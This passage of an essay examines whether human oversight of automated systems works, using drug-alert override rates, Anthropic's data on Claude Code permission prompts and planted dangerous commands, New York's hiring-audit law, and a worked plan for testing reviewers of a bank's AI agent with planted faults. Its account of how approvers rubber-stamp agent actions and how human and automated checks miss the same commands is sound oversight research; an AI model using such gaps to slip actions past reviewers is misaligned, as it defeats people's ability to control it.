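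Most drug interaction alerts don't change the doctor's order. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated that doctors override 79.8 percent of them (95 percent confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90 percent. Override rates differ so much between hospitals that neither average is a good guide to the rate at any particular one.

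Estimates of how many of these overrides were justified vary even more. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that between 3.2 percent and over 90 percent were inappropriate, depending on the study. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that between 29.4 and 100 percent were appropriate. In most of these studies, pharmacists or doctors judged the overrides against patients' records and published guidelines. Agreement between judges was high in the studies that reported it.

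One study of outpatient prescribing in that review shows why the override rate, the share of alerts that doctors overrode, is a poor measure on its own. The last column of the table is that rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77 percent | 92 percent | 6 percent |
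| Duplicate drug | 29 percent | 82 percent | 5 percent |
| Patient's age | 79 percent | 39 percent | 48 percent |
| Drug interaction | 60 percent | 12 percent | 53 percent |
| Kidney function | 78 percent | 12 percent | 69 percent |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. They were usually right to override the allergy alerts, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, but usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have missed this difference.

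Doctors are right to override many alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 alerts in patients' records and judged only 28 (7.3 percent) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts may well be higher. But a doctor who prescribes those drugs gets about thirteen irrelevant alerts for each relevant one.

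People often attribute high override rates to "alert fatigue", in which doctors dismiss alerts because they get too many irrelevant ones. Ray (2026), in a review of earlier systematic reviews, found that the criteria for alert fatigue are poorly defined. The harm is also uncertain, since only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

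AI coding agents are a closer comparison to the bank's console, because the software proposes an action and a person allows or refuses it. Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, because it was arguing for replacing it with auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user about each one.

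Most of the approved actions were probably harmless, so the 97 percent doesn't show how carefully people looked. Anthropic therefore also reported a test with planted cases. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which didn't run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused.

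The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files are at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is more worrying that the share of dangerous commands they blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, and the other 110 got past both. Those six are about 5 percent of the 116, a smaller share than people caught overall. A bank that adds a human reviewer behind an automated check shouldn't assume that the two will make unrelated mistakes.

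Experienced users seem to oversee Claude Code differently from beginners. An earlier Anthropic study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how people's use of the agent changes with experience. According to Blockchain News, new users automatically approve every action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

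This pattern fits people who have stopped checking each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a sensible way to use limited attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase in interruptions as small, and four percentage points is much less than the growth in automatic approval. Anthropic also cautioned that the default settings require approval for each action, so some of the growth in automatic approval may just reflect people changing the settings to suit themselves. People who reached 750 sessions also probably differed from those who gave up long before. None of these figures measure whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

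### New York City's law on hiring tools

Whole organisations can also meet a requirement without doing the checking it is meant to ensure. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to candidates. Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. They confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

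The others may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example if the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said that it didn't in any way. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell a violation from an exemption.

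An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters make the real decision. If those recruiters nearly always follow the tool's ranking, nominal human judgement has removed a check on the tool. (Human involvement makes no such difference under the draft guidelines for the EU AI Act.)

The published audits are not very reassuring either. Their main figure is the impact ratio, the share of one group that a tool selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. Officials in the United States often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. They couldn't tell whether this was because the tools were fair or because employers had withheld bad results. In a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined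 to publish it.

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find. Just over half had at least one ratio below 0.8, which is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit reports many ratios. Some audits could hardly have revealed a problem in the tool, including one that used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' scores.

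Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown, and the calculations left those applicants out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.8. If it also rejected 20 applicants of unknown sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33 percent, and the ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the published ratios could be below 0.8 under such a worst-case assumption, compared with 28 percent if the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

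Even a careful audit can miss discrimination if it covers too little. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5 percent of registered job seekers and 49.8 percent of those hired. An audit of the kind New York requires would have found no significant disparity. But the researchers followed applicants through each stage, including the keywords staff chose and the shortlists staff drew up, and found five disparities that were not visible in the overall figures.

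The city's enforcement had similar weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies. The city agency responsible had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent never reached the agency, so a count of complaints would have understated public dissatisfaction.

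The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so these figures may soon be out of date. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, more staff and a tougher approach to enforcement, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

### Does required oversight do more harm than good?

Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because officials can answer critics by pointing to the person overseeing the algorithm. If something goes wrong, that person may also take the blame for a decision the agency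 really made when it bought the system.

The invented bank could have the same problem. If engineers warn that the agent misreads payslips, someone may answer that reviewers will catch the mistakes, and the bank may launch an agent that it would otherwise have fixed first. If the reviewers then caught only a quarter of the mistakes, customers would be worse off than if the bank had never relied on reviewers. New York's audits have provided similar unwarranted reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

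Defenders of human oversight reply that these are failures of design and training, which an organisation can correct. Some evidence supports them. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of individual permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. Apparently the same kind of user will push back when asked less often and about something more meaningful. Many rejections may concern taste rather than safety, though, so the figure doesn't show that people catch more dangers this way. Doctors also tend to accept more alerts when the software ranks them by severity. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers find rare targets afterwards.

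But redesign doesn't always help much. The 2024 meta-analysis found high override rates even where hospitals had adjusted their software to show far fewer alerts. Newton (2026), who studied alert fatigue among junior doctors, recommends changing working practices as well as software, because the causes of fatigue differ. Anthropic responded to its results by taking most approvals away from users, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people check a few important actions much better than they check dozens of routine prompts. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether they do.

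Green would still allow people to oversee algorithms. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and that its proposed form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review the case. This seems right for the bank too. The defenders' evidence shows that good oversight is possible, but the bank can't claim that its own console provides it without testing its own reviewers.

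### When high approval is the right answer

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping. Suppose the bank's head of operations reports that 98 percent of reviewers signed in last month and that they approved 97 percent of the agent's 10,000 proposals. If only one proposal in 500 is faulty, perfect reviewers would stop 20 proposals and approve 99.8 percent. The bank's reviewers stopped 300, far more than the number of faulty proposals.

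The same caution applies to individual reviewers. One who has stopped nothing in six months may not be negligent, because she has decided only about 300 proposals. If 0.2 percent of proposals are faulty, the chance that none of hers was faulty is 0.998 to the power of 300, so about 55 percent of reviewers who make no mistakes would stop nothing in that time.

The bank can learn more by comparing how long reviewers spend on different cases. People who read the files should spend longer on long ones. If the typical approval takes 11 seconds for a two-page file and 12 seconds for a twelve-page file, most reviewers are probably deciding without reading. The bank should also compare the start of a long session with the end, since the testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

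The reasons people give for their decisions are useful if someone checks them. The most common reason doctors gave for overriding drug alerts was that they would monitor the patient. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that this reason revealed little about alert fatigue, but a hospital could check whether the monitoring took place. Likewise, the bank could pick 50 stops where the reviewer wrote that the income figure was wrong and compare each figure with the payslip. It shouldn't demand a written reason for every approval, because reviewers would soon paste in the same sentence each time.

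A reversal occurs when one person's decision overturns an earlier one. The bank should have a second person recheck all 300 stops without seeing the first reviewer's name or reason. Suppose five of the stopped proposals turn out to be faulty and 295 sound. Reviewers are then stopping about 3 percent of the sound proposals, and most of the affected customers are waiting needlessly.

Rechecking approvals is much less efficient. If 15 faulty proposals are hidden among 9,700 approvals, rechecking 1,000 approvals at three minutes each would take 50 hours and find one or two of the faulty proposals. The bank needs a way to see more faults without waiting for the agent to make them.

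### What airports learned from planted threats

Airport security has the same problem, because hardly any passengers carry a bomb. Many X-ray machines therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. The machine then shows her whether she found a planted image or missed one, and managers can calculate how many of the planted images she detects.

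In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (2005), Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied whether these results can be used to judge individual screeners. They recommended combining results over enough images to give a reliable score, and using a large library of threats representative of what screeners are supposed to find. They also advised allowing for each image's difficulty, because a gun seen from the side in a half-empty bag is much easier to spot than one seen end-on under a laptop.

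Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found that newly trained airport screeners in the United States, like the volunteers in earlier research, were more likely to miss a threat when threats were rare. Planted images therefore both measure detection and make threats seem less rare to screeners.

Planting faults to measure reviewers' catch rate can also change that rate. If the bank adds 40 planted faults to a month with 20 real ones, reviewers will see three times as many faults as before. This may make them more alert, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate will then apply only while the planting continues.

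### Forty planted faults at the bank

Suppose the bank gives 40 planted faults to 40 different reviewers over a month, and they catch ten. The estimated catch rate is 25 percent. With so few cases, the bank also needs a range. A common choice is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught, n is the number of planted cases and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.25 and n = 40, it runs from about 14 to 40 percent. The bank can't tell from this whether reviewers catch a sixth or a third of the faults, but it can be fairly sure that they catch fewer than half.

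If one proposal in 500 is faulty, there are 20 real faults a month. At a catch rate of 25 percent, reviewers stop five and miss 15. The ends of the interval for that rate give a range of 12 to 17 missed in a typical month. The reported figures of 98 percent signing in and 97 percent approved were accurate, but they did not show how many faults were getting through.

In practice, the bank wouldn't know that one proposal in 500 is faulty, but it can make a rough estimate of the number of faults from the two checks together. The second reviewer confirmed five real faults among the stops, and the planted cases suggest that reviewers catch a quarter of all faults, so there were probably about 20 faults (5 / 0.25). This estimate is very uncertain because both the count and the catch rate come from few cases.

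The interval calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which is why each one went to a different reviewer. Suppose the bank had instead given four cases to each of ten reviewers, some much better at this than others. If results from the same reviewer correlate at 0.3, the 40 cases contain only as much information as 40 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or about 21, independent cases. The interval would then run from about 11 to 46 percent.

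The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. Suppose half of the 40 were obvious (such as a missing payslip) and half were subtle (such as a payslip from the wrong month), and reviewers caught eight of the obvious faults and two of the subtle ones. If 80 percent of real faults are subtle, the catch rate for real faults is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40, or 16 percent, and about 17 of the 20 pass each month instead of 15.

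A low catch rate doesn't prove that reviewers are using the tool for show either, since people can look carefully and still miss faults. The bank can use the log to help tell the two apart. If reviewers opened the payslip in only 12 of the 40 cases and caught ten of those 12 faults, they usually notice a fault when they look, and the bank should ask why they so rarely look. If they opened 38 payslips and still caught only ten faults, they are trying, and the bank should improve the training or have the console show the two income figures side by side.

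After making a change, the bank can repeat the test. With 40 cases before and 40 after, it would detect a rise from 25 to 50 percent only about two times in three. Planting 40 cases a month for six months would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is a better basis for deciding whether the reviewers are an adequate safeguard.

### Being fair to the reviewers

Secretly testing reviewers can destroy the trust they need to report problems. The bank should tell them before the programme starts that some cases will be planted, why, and who will see the results. Airport screeners know that some of the threats on their screens are artificial, and the tests still work. The planted cases should count towards each reviewer's workload, and the console must prevent decisions on them from affecting real customers.

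The results shouldn't decide anyone's pay or job. With 40 planted faults a month among 200 reviewers, each person sees one about every five months, so five cases would take about two years. A reviewer who catches half of all faults has a 3 percent chance of missing all five. The chance is 24 percent for one who catches a quarter, which is the average here, so the bank could end up punishing someone for average performance. Reviewers who miss a fault should promptly be told what the clue was. If most people miss the same one, the bank should look first at the workload and the screen.

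Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted applications, perhaps without meaning to. If these look a little too tidy, the catch rate will rise while real faults keep getting through. The bank can reduce this risk by basing planted cases on the agent's real faults, with personal details changed, and by retiring each case after a few uses.

The bank can also test whether reviewers can tell planted faults from real ones. A few experienced reviewers who won't take part in the main test could each look at 20 faulty files, ten planted and ten real, and try to identify the planted ones. Someone who is guessing should get about ten files right, and has only about a 2 percent chance of getting 15 or more. If several reviewers do that well, the bank needs to make its planted faults more realistic. It should also keep rechecking a sample of real approvals, because if the catch rate rises only for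 planted faults, reviewers have got better at passing the test without getting better at their job.
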